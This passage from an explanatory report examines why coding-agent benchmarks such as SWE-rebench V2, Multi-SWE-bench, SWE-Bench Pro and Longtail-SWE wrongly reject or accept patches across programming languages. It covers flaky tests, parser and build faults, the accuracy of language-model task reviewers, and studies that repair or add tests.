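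*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) has tasks in 20 languages, so it had to handle many ways of building projects and reporting test results. The paper describes several faults that are more likely in some languages than others.

In Scala and other languages that run on the Java virtual machine, the order and names of tests in the printed log can change between runs. If the shop library were written in Scala and the name of its test for negative stock included a number that changed each time, the grader would not find the old name and would record a failure, even though the test had passed. A parser might also match a result to the wrong test if two tests run at once and their output mixes. Badertdinov and colleagues avoid both problems, where the tools allow it, by reading a structured XML report instead of the printed log.

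C and C++ have a different problem because their tests run a compiled program. If the grader applies a patch without recompiling the project, it tests the old program. The new test for negative stock then fails however good the patch is, and the older tests still pass even if the patch has broken something. Rerunning the reference patch reveals this fault, since even the developers' fix fails the new test. Badertdinov and colleagues prevent it by having their setup agent add a command that rebuilds the project after each patch.

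C++ projects also use several test runners, including CTest, GoogleTest and Catch2, which print results in different formats. In SWE-rebench V2, a language model writes the log parsers from sample logs and gets up to five more attempts if a parser fails. One or two parsers are enough for a project in most languages, but C and C++ projects can need more specialised ones. Each additional format is another chance for a mistake like the one in the Jest parser.

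Some graders run without a network connection to avoid missing downloads, but this can make them reject correct patches. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) describes Lego-RL, a system that gives the grader a stored set of Go libraries based on the reference patch. An equally correct patch that uses a different library might fail because the grader can't download it. The reference patch has every library it needs, so rerunning it would never reveal this problem. Finding the error requires testing the environment with other correct patches too.

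### Are flaky tests more common outside Python?

Early research on flaky tests focused mostly on Java. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (Gruber, 2021) extended it to 876,186 tests in 22,352 Python projects. It found 7,571 flaky tests, or 0.9 percent, and concluded that flaky tests were about as common in Python as in Java.

The causes differed, though. In Python, 59 percent of the flaky tests depended on the order in which tests ran, for example because one test relied on data left by another. Faults in the test infrastructure caused another 28 percent, and most of the rest involved network access or random numbers.

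*An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (Hashemi, Tahir and Rasheed, 2022) examined 452 code changes from large projects. Most of the flakiness came from timing problems between concurrent operations, such as a test checking a result before it was ready. The next most common causes were operating system differences and unstable networks. The study covers only flaky tests that developers had noticed and dealt with, so it doesn't give the share of JavaScript tests that are flaky.

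*Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022), a review of research and practitioners' writing, predicts fewer timing problems in JavaScript than in Java because JavaScript normally runs on a single thread. This is compatible with Hashemi and colleagues' findings, because timing can cause most of JavaScript's flaky tests even if Java has more timing problems overall. The review also predicts that differences between machines will affect C more than Java, since Java's virtual machine hides some of them.

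*Test Flakiness Across Programming Languages* (2023), a post on the software research blog It Will Never Work in Theory, presents a study by Keila Costa and colleagues of flaky tests in C, Go, Java, JavaScript and Python. They sorted reports of flaky tests into 13 causes, five of which accounted for 78 percent of the reports. Some causes, including timing problems, were common to several languages. The study compares causes and repairs, so it can't show which language has the most flaky tests.

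The difference in causes may matter more to a benchmark than the overall rate of flaky tests. A grader usually runs a Python project's tests in the same order, so a test that depends on order will tend to always pass or always fail. If it always fails, the builders will notice when they run the reference patch and can drop it. A timing problem in a JavaScript test can stay hidden during that run and cause the grader to wrongly reject an agent's patch months later. Two languages with the same share of flaky tests could therefore have different shares of wrong verdicts.

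A few validation runs won't find most flaky tests. Gruber estimates that it takes 170 runs on average to be 95 percent sure a test isn't flaky. A test that fails in about 1.75 percent of runs would need that many, and three runs would catch it only 5 percent of the time. Badertdinov and colleagues rerun a project's tests once to confirm that installation works, then validate each task with one run before the fix and one after.

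### Long test suites multiply small risks

If each test fails by chance with probability q, and a patch must pass all n tests, the chance of a false rejection is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each test fails once in 10,000 runs, a correct patch would fail a task with 120 tests, about the average for Python, 1.2 percent of the time. Svelte tasks in Multi-SWE-bench have 4,904 tests on average, and a correct patch would fail a task of that size 39 percent of the time.

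One failure in 10,000 test runs is a plausible rate. If 0.9 percent of tests are flaky, as in Gruber's sample, and each fails in 1.75 percent of runs, the average is about 1.5 failures per 10,000. Without the order-dependent tests, the average is about 0.6.

The calculation also assumes that tests fail independently, but they often don't. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) found that 75 percent of flaky tests belonged to groups that tended to fail together, averaging 13.5 tests each. The usual causes were unstable networks and external services. If one lost connection makes 13 tests fail, the patch is rejected once, but the calculation treats those tests as 13 separate chances of rejection.

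The table applies the same failure rate to the average number of required tests in each language. The last column assumes that three-quarters of the tests are in groups of 13.5 that pass or fail together.

| Language | Required tests per task | Correct patches rejected, independent failures | Correct patches rejected, grouped failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 123 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Java | 401 | 3.9% | 1.2% |
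| TypeScript | 5,163 | 40.3% | 14.6% |
| JavaScript | 3,779 | 31.5% | 10.9% |
| Go | 1,941 | 17.6% | 5.8% |
| Rust | 640 | 6.2% | 1.9% |
| C | 894 | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| C++ | 50 | 0.5% | 0.2% |

At these rates, an agent that writes correct patches for 70 percent of tasks in both languages would score 21 points lower in JavaScript than in Python if failures were independent, or 7 points lower if they were grouped. Individual tests would be equally reliable in both languages. Most of the difference comes from Multi-SWE-bench running whole test suites. In C++, where the recorded suites are short, chance failures would lower the agent's score less than in Python.

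These rates are hypothetical, but they would be easy to test by running the reference patches for Multi-SWE-bench's 356 JavaScript tasks once more. The run would reject about 112 patches if the independent estimate were right, or about 39 if the grouped estimate were right. If it rejected only two or three, suite length could not explain much of the language gap.

Long suites also make it more likely that builders will mistake an accidental failure in their first run for a fail-to-pass test and admit a task that needs no fix. If a candidate has 4,904 tests and none of them checks the requested change, the chance of at least one such failure is 39 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for a candidate with 120 tests.

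Discarding every task whose reference patch fails once doesn't solve the problem of flaky tests. If all the tests in a long suite carry the same small risk of failing at random, the remaining tasks are just as flaky as the discarded ones. Taking a majority verdict over 11 runs only lowers the chance of a false failure on an average Svelte task from 39 percent to 22 percent.

Combining the results test by test works better. If the grader runs the suite twice and counts a test as failed only when it fails both times, the chance of a false rejection falls to about 0.005 percent, assuming independent failures. To avoid accepting bad patches that pass by luck, the grader can apply this rule to the pass-to-pass tests and still require the fail-to-pass tests to pass both times. Rerunning won't help with a missing download or a broken log parser, which give the same wrong result every time.

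## Automated review of tasks by language models

Reviewing one task by hand takes about an hour and costs about $100, according to figures cited in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*. Badertdinov and colleagues had 41,349 working tasks in 20 languages to check for SWE-rebench V2, which would have cost about $4 million to review manually, but they used language models instead. The same models can review tasks in every language, which avoids ByteDance's problem of having a separate group of annotators for each. But models may review Python tasks more accurately than Scala or Rust tasks, and readers could mistake that difference in accuracy for a difference between the tasks.

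### Filtering and labelling SWE-rebench V2

Badertdinov and colleagues started with 29.5 million pull requests. Of these, 805,598 had both tests and a linked issue, and 41,349 became tasks with at least one fail-to-pass test. Three models (gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2) then scored each issue text on a question adapted from OpenAI's annotation instructions. A task stayed only if all three rated the issue clear enough to work from. This stage also excluded tasks with potentially sensitive information. In total, it removed 22 percent of the tasks and left 32,079, with Python and Go each making up about a fifth.

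Each model received the issue, the reference patch and the test patch. Its instructions were to imagine an engineer with full access to the code, but the model had no such access, so it couldn't check whether a detail missing from the issue appeared elsewhere in the project. If the invented shop library already had a `NegativePriceError`, an engineer might guess the name `NegativeStockError`, but the model couldn't take that into account.

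In a separate step, gpt-oss-120b gave each task a diagnostic label. Badertdinov and colleagues developed the labels after running seven models on 300 tasks in five languages and studying the failures. The examples in the table are invented.

| Label | Meaning | Example in the shop library |
|---|---|---|
| A | The issue is clear and the tests match it | The issue names the error type that the tests expect |
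| B1 | A correct fix may fail because of tests for unrelated code | A pricing test breaks when `set_stock` starts refusing numbers |
| B2 | The tests expect names or signatures that the issue omits | The test requires `NegativeStockError` |
| B3 | Essential information is behind an external link | "See the wiki for the values to refuse" |
| B4 | The issue lacks the expected behaviour, steps to reproduce or acceptance criteria | "`set_stock` is wrong for negative numbers" |
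| B5 | The reference patch contains unrelated changes that the tests may need | The developer also renamed a module that the test imports |
| B6 | The task needs specialist knowledge that neither the issue nor the repository supplies | The test expects an accounting rule for returned goods |
| B7 | The reference patch contains tests | The new test is in the same file as `set_stock` |

B7 is likely to be more common in Rust, where tests often share a file with the code. If a required test exists only in the reference patch, an agent's patch can fail simply because the test is missing. As a possible remedy for B2, the dataset includes a short model-written description of the new or changed functions and classes that the tests call. Users can add this description to the issue text.

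Badertdinov and colleagues release the labels for each task, but their paper doesn't total them by language. Anyone with the dataset could do so, though the totals would be hard to interpret because the paper reports no check of the labels against human judgement. The model also assigns B6 without seeing the repository, even though the definition of B6 depends on the repository's contents.

### How many vague issues the filter misses

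The paper tests the issue-clarity filter against OpenAI's human labels for 1,699 Python tasks, using the same worst-score rule. Precision is the share of a model's flags that match the human labels, and recall is the share of human-flagged issues that the model also flags.

| Prompt | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's question, with the issue only | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| The same, rewritten with extra advice | 0.66 | 0.40 |
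| The prompt from SPICE, an earlier automated reviewer | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| OpenAI's question, with the issue and both patches (chosen) | 0.83 | 0.10 |

These figures measure how well the model detected underspecified issues with the chosen prompt. If the model had instead approved only a tenth of the clear issues, its accuracy would have been about 0.43, not the reported 0.65. The model therefore flagged about 78 of the 1,699 issues as underspecified. It was right about 65 of them and missed about 586 other underspecified issues. A model that approved every issue would have had an accuracy of 0.62.

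Badertdinov and colleagues chose this prompt because they wanted high precision, which means losing few sound tasks. This is reasonable for a training set, where volume matters, but the filter does little to clean a benchmark. Applied to the 1,699 tasks, it would have lowered the share of underspecified issues from 38 percent to 36 percent.

Showing the model the patches more than halved its recall. Perhaps an issue looks clearer to a model that has already seen the answer.

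Some of the missed issues were marginal, because one annotator's objection was enough to count them as underspecified. The counts in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* imply that all three annotators objected to only about 61 of the issue texts. The model flagged a similar number, 78, but the paper doesn't report whether they were the same tasks.

The full filter should also catch more than a single model does, because it removes a task if any of its three models flags it. Badertdinov and colleagues published no test of this rule with the chosen prompt. They tested a "consensus" of the three models with an older prompt, and its recall was only 0.06. Removing every task that at least one model flags can't give lower recall than the best single model, so the consensus apparently required all three to flag a task. The recall of the filter they used is therefore unknown, even for Python.

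The share of tasks the filter removed from the full collection is also hard to explain from the calibration. It removed 22 percent, but if each of the three models had flagged 4.6 percent of tasks, as the tested one did in Python, together they could have removed at most 14 percent. The other two models may flag more, and the exclusion of sensitive information accounts for some of the removals. The wider collection may have vaguer issues than SWE-bench's 12 well-known libraries. The models may also flag issues in other programming languages more readily. The paper reports only a total for this stage, so readers can't tell how much each factor contributed. The filter prompt describes all tasks as coming from "open-source Python repositories", whatever language they are in.

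With recall this low, even a small difference in the model's error rates between languages would badly distort a comparison. Suppose 38 percent of issues are underspecified in both Python and Rust. The model catches a tenth of them, but it wrongly flags 1.3 percent of clear issues in Python and 5 percent in Rust. It would then flag 4.6 percent of all Python issues and 6.9 percent of all Rust issues. Correcting both figures with Python's error rates would give an estimated underspecified share of 38 percent for Python and about 65 percent for Rust.

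### Testing the same reviewers inside and outside Python

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* provides the most direct test of whether model reviewers work equally well across languages. It compares several automated reviewers with human labels from OpenAI's Python review and from Multi-SWE-bench's review of seven other languages. The test sets are drawn from tasks on which all annotators agreed. The set for issue clarity contains 300 Python tasks and 573 in the other languages, and the set for test quality contains 165 and 348, respectively.

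The reviewers include a plain prompt, SPICE, and the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, which could explore each repository. The paper's own system, ExLabel, first reviews tasks that people have already labelled, compares its answers with theirs, and writes down general lessons. It then retrieves the relevant lessons when it reviews a new task. The table shows results with every reviewer running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. A false flag is a flag on a task that the annotators considered sound.

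| Reviewer | Defective tasks flagged, Python | Defective tasks flagged, other languages | False flags, Python | False flags, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Issue clarity* | | | | |
| Plain prompt | 55.6% | 50.0% | 5.7% | 20.3% |
| SPICE | 100.0% | 73.1% | 28.7% | 44.4% |
| Codex | 55.6% | 34.6% | 3.6% | 16.3% |
| Claude Code | 55.6% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 21.0% |
| ExLabel | 61.1% | 34.6% | 2.5% | 5.9% |
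| *Test quality* | | | | |
| Plain prompt | 7.1% | 12.9% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| SPICE | 89.3% | 69.4% | 23.9% | 47.6% |
| Codex | 30.4% | 33.9% | 4.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude Code | 19.6% | 30.7% | 4.6% | 9.4% |
| ExLabel | 92.9% | 59.7% | 21.1% | 30.1% |

The most consistent difference between Python and other languages is in false flags on issue clarity. The false-flag rate was higher outside Python in all 18 combinations of reviewer type and underlying model that the paper tested (six types, three models). With the plain prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 8.7 percent of the Python issues and 21.6 percent of the others, while the annotators flagged 6.0 and 4.5 percent. Someone relying on that model would conclude that vague issues are more than twice as common outside Python, but the annotators found them slightly less common there.

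The recall figures for issue clarity are less reliable because the test sets contain only 18 underspecified Python issues and 26 in the other languages.

It is less clear that the models make more mistakes. ByteDance's annotators may have been more lenient about issue texts than OpenAI's. If some of the issues they passed are vague, the models were right to flag those. The comparison can't distinguish weaker reviewing by the models from more lenient labeling by the annotators.

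The results for test quality have a similar complication, because OpenAI's annotators looked for over-strict tests and ByteDance's probably looked partly for thin ones. SPICE and ExLabel reproduce the Python labels far better than the labels for other languages. A shortage of examples doesn't explain ExLabel's drop, because it learned from about twice as many labelled tasks in other languages as in Python. Codex and Claude Code flagged few of the defective tasks in any language and show no such drop in recall.

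Access to the repository can mislead a reviewer. In the Django task whose test requires an exact deprecation warning, both reviewing agents found other Django tests that check exact warnings and took them as evidence that the wording was intended behaviour. Django's developers may write tests this way, but a coding agent that words the warning differently still fails.

All the results outside Python are averages over seven languages, so a reviewer could do well in Java and badly in C without the table showing it.

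The share of tasks removed can depend more on the reviewer than on the programming language. The same paper ran the reviewers, all using GPT-5.6 Luna, on 5,000 tasks from the original SWE-rebench, a Python collection. The plain prompt removed 43 percent of the tasks, ExLabel 66 percent and SPICE 82 percent. A model trained on the tasks ExLabel kept resolved 66.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.4 percent for one trained on all 5,000. This suggests that ExLabel removed many harmful tasks, but it doesn't establish that 66 percent of the tasks were defective.

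### Pull requests that don't match their issues

*PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) looked for tasks whose pull request and issue don't match. After the categories were worked out on SWE-bench Verified, the same two annotators labeled all 2,438 tasks in SWE-Gym, a Python training set, and all 300 in SWE-bench Multilingual. Using the same annotators avoids the difference in human standards between Python and other languages. They agreed closely on whether a task was mismatched, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure similar to Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.91.

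| Mismatch | SWE-bench Verified (Python, screened) | SWE-Gym (Python, unscreened) | SWE-bench Multilingual (other languages, screened) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 13.6% | 44.3% | 24.3% |
| The pull request does more than the issue asks | 4.4% | 17.6% | 11.0% |
| Later discussion completes or changes the issue | 3.6% | 14.0% | 4.3% |
| The tests require exact text that the issue omits | 0.2% | 15.9% | 3.0% |
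| The merged fix was incomplete or caused new bugs | 6.0% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The two Python sets differ from each other more than either differs from the multilingual one, which suggests that screening has a larger effect than language. The last row is the most useful for comparing languages because screening has little effect on it. A reviewer who reads only the task can rarely tell that its fix later needed repair. The share of such tasks is about the same in all three sets, and the two-point difference between Python and the other languages could be due to chance.

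A faulty fix can also make a task flaky. In one SymPy task, the merged fix resolved the reported problem but introduced random test failures, which the developers repaired later.

Wang and colleagues built an automated checker that has access to more information than most reviewers. It reads the issue's discussion thread and the pull request's description and review comments, and it can search GitHub for related pull requests. Three specialised agents each look for a different kind of mismatch, a fourth combines their findings, and a fifth checks the result against the code.

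Run on GPT-5.3 Codex, the checker caught 91 percent of the mismatched tasks in SWE-Gym and 75 percent in SWE-bench Multilingual. The published precision figures imply that it wrongly flagged 14 percent of the sound tasks in SWE-Gym but only 4 percent in the multilingual set. All four models tested raised fewer false flags outside Python, the reverse of the pattern *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* found for issue clarity. Khandpur's hand screening may have left fewer borderline tasks for the checker to get wrong. Whatever the cause, no single adjustment would make model reviews comparable across languages.

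Two automated reviewers can also flag different tasks as bad. Wang and colleagues compared their checker with SPICE on 644 Python tasks. SPICE flagged 143, theirs flagged 281, and 78 tasks appeared on both lists. Two random lists of those lengths would share about 62 tasks. The reviewers check for different defects, so this doesn't make either one wrong, but the defect rate from one can't be used as an estimate of the other's.

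### The audits of SWE-Bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks, which are in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. An automated filter read each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews of those tasks followed.

In the first review, investigator agents built on Codex worked inside each repository, where they could run the tests and read nearby code to see whether a missing detail could reasonably be inferred. After the agents had made several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In total, 200 tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark, were judged broken.

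In the second review, five engineers examined each flagged task. They formed a view from the problem statement, tests and reference patch before looking at the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1 percent) broken. The company summarises the two results as an estimate of about 30 percent.

The agents and engineers agreed on the type of defect in 74 percent of cases. The main types were thin tests, over-strict tests, underspecified prompts and misleading prompts. The largest disagreement was about thin tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1 percent. Agents may therefore undercount the defect that raises scores.

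Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the first filter passed, so the audit would miss any defects among them. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes one person's audit of the whole set, which found 15 to 24 percent of tasks unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass.

OpenAI doesn't report its audit results separately for the four languages. If the company published its verdict on each task, readers could check whether over-strict tests are more common in Go than in Python. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) covers 168 benchmarks and reports critical issues in more than 25.7 percent of tasks, but this figure combines nine fields and isn't broken down by programming language.

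*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* comes closest to a comparison across languages. It applied one method to the Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the mixed-language tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. The method gives two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the test patch and what the agent is told. It withholds the reference patch so they can't treat the developer's solution as the only correct one. The method flags a task as over-strict if both models judge that some reasonable, correct fix would fail the tests. It flagged 23 percent of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35 percent in SWE-Bench Pro.

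The method worked better on the Python benchmark, where it caught 65 of 67 tasks that OpenAI's annotators had unanimously judged over-strict. On SWE-Bench Pro, it caught 35 of 45 tasks that others had repaired for the same reason. The paper attributes the difference to SWE-Bench Pro's longer task descriptions, which make it look as if the agent had been told about more of the tests' requirements. But the models also get extra help with Python, the only language for which the prompt marks where each required test appears in the patch.

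The method wrongly flagged 4 of 94 sound tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or about 4 percent. Nobody has measured this rate for SWE-Bench Pro, because there is no comparable set of tasks known to be sound. If SWE-Bench Pro's rate were also 4 percent, the correction formula would put the true share of over-strict tasks at about 42 percent in SWE-Bench Pro and 21 percent in SWE-bench Verified. If SWE-Bench Pro's rate were 24 percent, the two shares would be equal. GPT-6.1 Sol on its own wrongly flagged 18 percent of the sound Python tasks.

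## Grading the same patches again with better tests

Storing an agent's patches and grading them again with improved tests directly shows how much defective tasks change its score, which a count of those tasks doesn't. The patches stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the grader. In the error model, p is constant and only s and f can change.

The result depends on the new tests being right. If a patch fails the old tests and passes the new ones, either the old tests rejected a correct patch or the new tests accepted a wrong one.

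Scores rose when Dobrovolskii and colleagues repaired tests in 13 less common languages, but fell when two studies of Python tasks, *UTBoost* and one by Yu and colleagues, added tests.

### How Longtail-SWE repairs a task

Languages such as Haskell, Scala and Swift have fewer suitable pull requests than Python, so throwing out every faulty task would leave too few to form a benchmark. For Longtail-SWE, which has 202 tasks from 129 projects, Dobrovolskii and colleagues tried to repair faulty tasks instead. An AI agent first installs each project and checks its tests, editing some of them. The task then enters a loop:

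1. A model called the solver attempts the task, and the grader runs the tests on its patch.
2. Another model, the judge, compares the solver's work and test results with the issue, the reference patch and the tests. It decides whether a failure was the solver's mistake or the task's fault, and whether a patch that passed is really correct.
3. If the task is at fault, a repair agent edits the tests or adds clarifications to the end of the issue text. It may not change the reference patch.
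4. The system reruns the edited tests. At least one must fail without the reference patch, and all of them must pass with it.
5. If only the tests changed, the system grades the stored patches again. If the issue text changed, the solver makes a new attempt.

In the invented shop library, a solver's patch that raises `ValueError` for negative stock would fail a test that expects `NegativeStockError`. The judge should detect that the issue never mentions that name, and the repair agent could then make the test accept any error. If another solver's patch passed the looser test but rejected only -1, the judge should request tests with other negative numbers.

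A task leaves the loop when three judge models have accepted it in turn. The 237 tasks that reached the last stage took 4.2 rounds on average and at most 14. In that stage, people and AI models examined 5,688 stored attempts at these tasks, made further repairs and dropped 35 tasks.

### The same patches under old and repaired tests

In 63 of the 202 tasks, the issue text didn't change during repair. This let Dobrovolskii and colleagues grade the same patches with both versions of the tests. The patches came from three attempts per task by Claude Opus 5.5 and ten by Qwen 3.8 27B, a much weaker model.

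| Result on the 63 tasks | Old tests | Repaired tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, average over three attempts | 29.1% | 67.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, tasks passed at least once | 36.5% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, tasks passed every time | 20.6% | 54.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, average over ten attempts | 15.2% | 31.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, tasks passed at least once | 36.5% | 68.3% |

Of Claude's 189 patches, 55 passed the old tests and 127 passed the repaired ones. The increase of 72 is a net figure, since some patches that passed the old tests failed the repaired ones. The number of tasks that Claude passed at least once rose from 23 to 49, so in at least 26 tasks, all three of its patches failed the old tests and at least one passed the repaired ones.

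The two models' scores allow a rough estimate of the old tests' error rates. If the repaired tests are always right, p is 67.2 percent for Claude and 31.0 percent for Qwen. If the old tests also had the same s and f for both models, then s − f is the gap between the models under the old tests (13.9 points) divided by the gap under the repaired ones (36.2 points), or about 0.38. Substituting this into either model's old score gives an s of about 0.42 and an f of about 0.03. On these assumptions, the old tests rejected more than half of the correct patches and accepted very few wrong ones.

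### One false rejection and one false acceptance

The paper describes two of the 63 tasks in detail. One comes from amoc, a load-testing tool written in Erlang. Erlang programs can store text as a list of characters or as a binary, which is a block of bytes. Strings in Elixir, a related language, are binaries. The issue is a request for amoc to accept a binary as the description of a setting, so that Elixir users can write ordinary strings.

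All three of Claude's patches added support for descriptions written as binaries and left the handling of character lists alone. They failed the old tests because those tests also required amoc to convert character lists into binaries. The reference patch does this, but the issue doesn't ask for it. The repaired tests still require a binary to come through unchanged, but they accept any way of storing a character list, and the same three patches pass. Most programmers would probably agree that the old tests were unfair, though amoc's developers may have had good reasons to store every description in the same form.

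The other task comes from the Cardano blockchain's ledger software, which is written in Haskell. A Haskell program can put off a calculation until it needs the result, and the NoThunks library checks for calculations left unfinished. The task is to remove support for this check from certain error types throughout the code. One of Claude's patches removed it in many places but missed five types in one part of the project. The old tests covered only five types, all in a different part, so they accepted the patch. The patch fails five of the 74 checks in the repaired tests, one for each type it missed.

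Changing the tests alone can't repair every task. In the Julia package FlexiChains, a 68-word issue asks for a way to merge two statistical summaries. The tests also check which value is kept when both summaries contain the same entry, what appears where an entry is missing, and how to merge three or more summaries. The repair agent left these tests unchanged and expanded the issue to 401 words. A patch written from the original issue can't be compared fairly with one written from the expanded issue, so this task is not among the 63.

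### How far the 38-point rise can be trusted

The 63 tasks are not a random sample of tasks in these languages. Each entered the benchmark only after three judges had accepted the repaired version. The experiment also excludes tasks whose issue text needed changes, so it leaves out many cases where the repair agent added a missing name to the issue. The 38-point result can't be applied to the other 139 tasks or to another benchmark.

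The old tests weren't always the developers' own either. The agent that installed each project could already change the project's tests, and it did so in 61 percent of one group of 539 tasks. Its instructions included adding missing checks, so it may have introduced some of the strict requirements that the loop later removed. The paper doesn't separate these from requirements the developers wrote.

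Some of the scored models also took part in the repair. GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K3 worked as solvers and judges. Claude Opus 5.5 helped with the final review, so it may have influenced the tests that graded its own patches. Qwen provides a partial check because it repaired nothing and its score also doubled. But Dobrovolskii and colleagues used Qwen to choose the difficult tasks, dropping most of those it solved in all three trial runs, which probably lowered its score on the tasks that remained.

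Repairs can also make a task too easy. The judges see failed patches that look correct, which could encourage them to loosen a fair test. If a third of the 72 extra passes were wrong patches, the old tests would have lowered Claude's score by about 25 points instead of 38. Nobody has published an independent audit of the finished tasks, and Dobrovolskii and colleagues acknowledge they would need one to establish the benchmark's error rate.

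The experiment has no Python control, which is its most serious limit for comparing languages. The same loop might raise Python scores by just as much. A control would need Python tasks of a similar size, because a large new feature usually introduces more names that the issue doesn't mention, whatever the language. Dobrovolskii and colleagues gave priority to larger changes when they couldn't process every candidate, and their reference patches add 415 lines on average, compared with 29 in SWE-bench Multilingual.

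### Defect rates before repair

Kimi K3 sorted 3,261 candidates for Longtail-SWE using the diagnostic labels from SWE-rebench V2. It labelled 1,096 (34 percent) as sound (A), 1,408 (43 percent) as having tests that require names, signatures or values absent from the issue (B2), and 136 (4 percent) as having tests that might depend on incidental details of the reference patch (B5). It found other problems in the remaining 19 percent.

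Dobrovolskii and colleagues also ran the older SWE-rebench V2 procedure, which keeps only tasks with label A. Of these, 364 could be built and passed the checks with the reference patch. A single judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, then flagged at least one fault in 328 (90 percent). It flagged 300 for tests that required undocumented interfaces or exact outputs, and 323 for tests that covered too little.

According to the judge, at least 295 of the 364 tasks had both faults. This could explain why the estimate of f above is so low even though thin tests seem to be common. If a test suite requires one particular name, it rejects nearly every patch that uses another, including wrong patches that its other checks would have missed. Loosening such a suite without adding checks would make it accept some correct patches it had rejected, but also some wrong ones.

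Kimi K3 had labelled all 364 tasks as sound, but GPT-5.6 Luna faulted nine in ten of them. Luna followed a more thorough procedure, but it may also have applied a stricter standard than most developers would think reasonable.

### How well people and judges agreed

Dobrovolskii and colleagues checked the judges by asking two engineers to review 65 tasks from different languages and stages of the process. One engineer found 44 defective and the other found 41. They gave the same verdict on only 40 of the 65 tasks.

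Cohen's kappa measures how much of this agreement goes beyond chance. The engineers agreed on 61.5 percent of tasks. If each had given the same number of each verdict but at random, they would have agreed on about 54.6 percent. Kappa divides the improvement over chance, 6.9 points, by the largest possible improvement, 45.4 points, which gives 0.15.

The counts imply that both engineers independently flagged 30 tasks, or 46 percent. After they discussed their 25 disagreements, the total rose to 51, or 78 percent. In most of the disagreements, one engineer had noticed a defect that the other had missed but accepted when they talked. On average, each engineer had found about 79 percent of the defects on the final list. The low kappa therefore means that one person's review of a task is unreliable, not that the engineers disagreed about what counts as a defect.

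Together, the three judges rejected 49 of the 51 defective tasks but accepted only 7 of the 14 sound ones. Correcting for these error rates with the error model's formula would lower the 90 percent defect rate to 87 percent. If the judges wrongly flagged three-quarters of all sound tasks, which a sample of 14 can't rule out, the corrected rate would be 72 percent. These figures are approximate, because a single judge probably flags fewer tasks than three do. But false flags are unlikely to account for most of the 90 percent, unless the engineers were also too strict.

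### Adding tests to the Python tasks

The Python studies looked for wrong patches that the official tests had accepted. *UTBoost* used GPT-4o to choose where to add new tests in each project and to write up to 61 versions of them. The researchers ran the new tests on the reference patch and on agents' patches that had already passed the official tests. If the results differed, two researchers read the patches and tests to decide whether the original tests were insufficient.

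For example, one task from seaborn, a charting library, is to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. The original test has missing values in both. One agent's patch removes missing values from each input separately, then raises an error if the two are no longer the same length. It passes the original test but fails a new one in which only x has a missing value.

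The study found inadequate tests in 36 tasks, 26 of them in SWE-bench Verified and 23 in SWE-bench Lite, with 13 in both. Of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests for the 26 Verified tasks, 92 failed the new tests.

Many of the other errors came from the parser, the program that reads the test logs. Django's logs sometimes split a test's name and result across two lines, and the official parser then recorded a comment, such as "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. Correcting the parser changed the recorded tests in 54 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks and exposed 79 wrongly accepted patches, so parser errors can raise scores as well as lower them. The researchers found 169 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified, and only the parser correction caught 77 of them.

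Yu and colleagues searched much harder for thin tests, using GPT-5 in two stages. In the first, the model writes extra tests, loosens any that seem tied to the reference patch, and adds more for relevant lines of code that the tests never run. In the second, it writes subtly wrong versions of the reference patch that still pass the official tests, then writes new tests to catch them. Sun and colleagues discarded bugs of this kind when they built *SWE-Mutation*.

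The new tests rejected 2,184 (about 20 percent) of the 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that the official tests had accepted. At least one accepted patch failed in 251 of the 500 tasks, and the agents' scores fell by 14.6 points on average. On the same patches, the tests from *UTBoost* rejected only 105 and lowered scores by 0.7 points. The number of false acceptances researchers find therefore depends heavily on how hard they look. If one group used a thorough method in Python and another used a lighter one in Java, the difference in method could easily hide any difference between the languages.

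These figures also give an estimate of f in the error model. If each of the 30 agents attempted all 500 tasks, they submitted 15,000 patches. If the new tests are right and the official tests never rejected a correct patch, 6,143 of those patches were wrong. The official tests accepted 2,184 of the wrong patches, so f was about 0.36.

### When a new test is too strict

Some of the new tests required details that the issue didn't mention, a fault OpenAI's reviewers had also found in developers' tests. In a task from the testing tool pytest, the reference patch shortens a displayed value to 42 characters. The issue doesn't mention a limit, but a generated test rejected any output longer than 42 characters. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand, found such tests in 53 and corrected them. Without those 53 tasks, the average drop in score would be 11.2 points instead of 14.6.

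The researchers also examined 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. In one Django task, for example, the issue says that a "Save as new" button should appear for users who have permission to add records. One agent's patch also required permission to change existing records, so users who could add records but not change them would never see the button.

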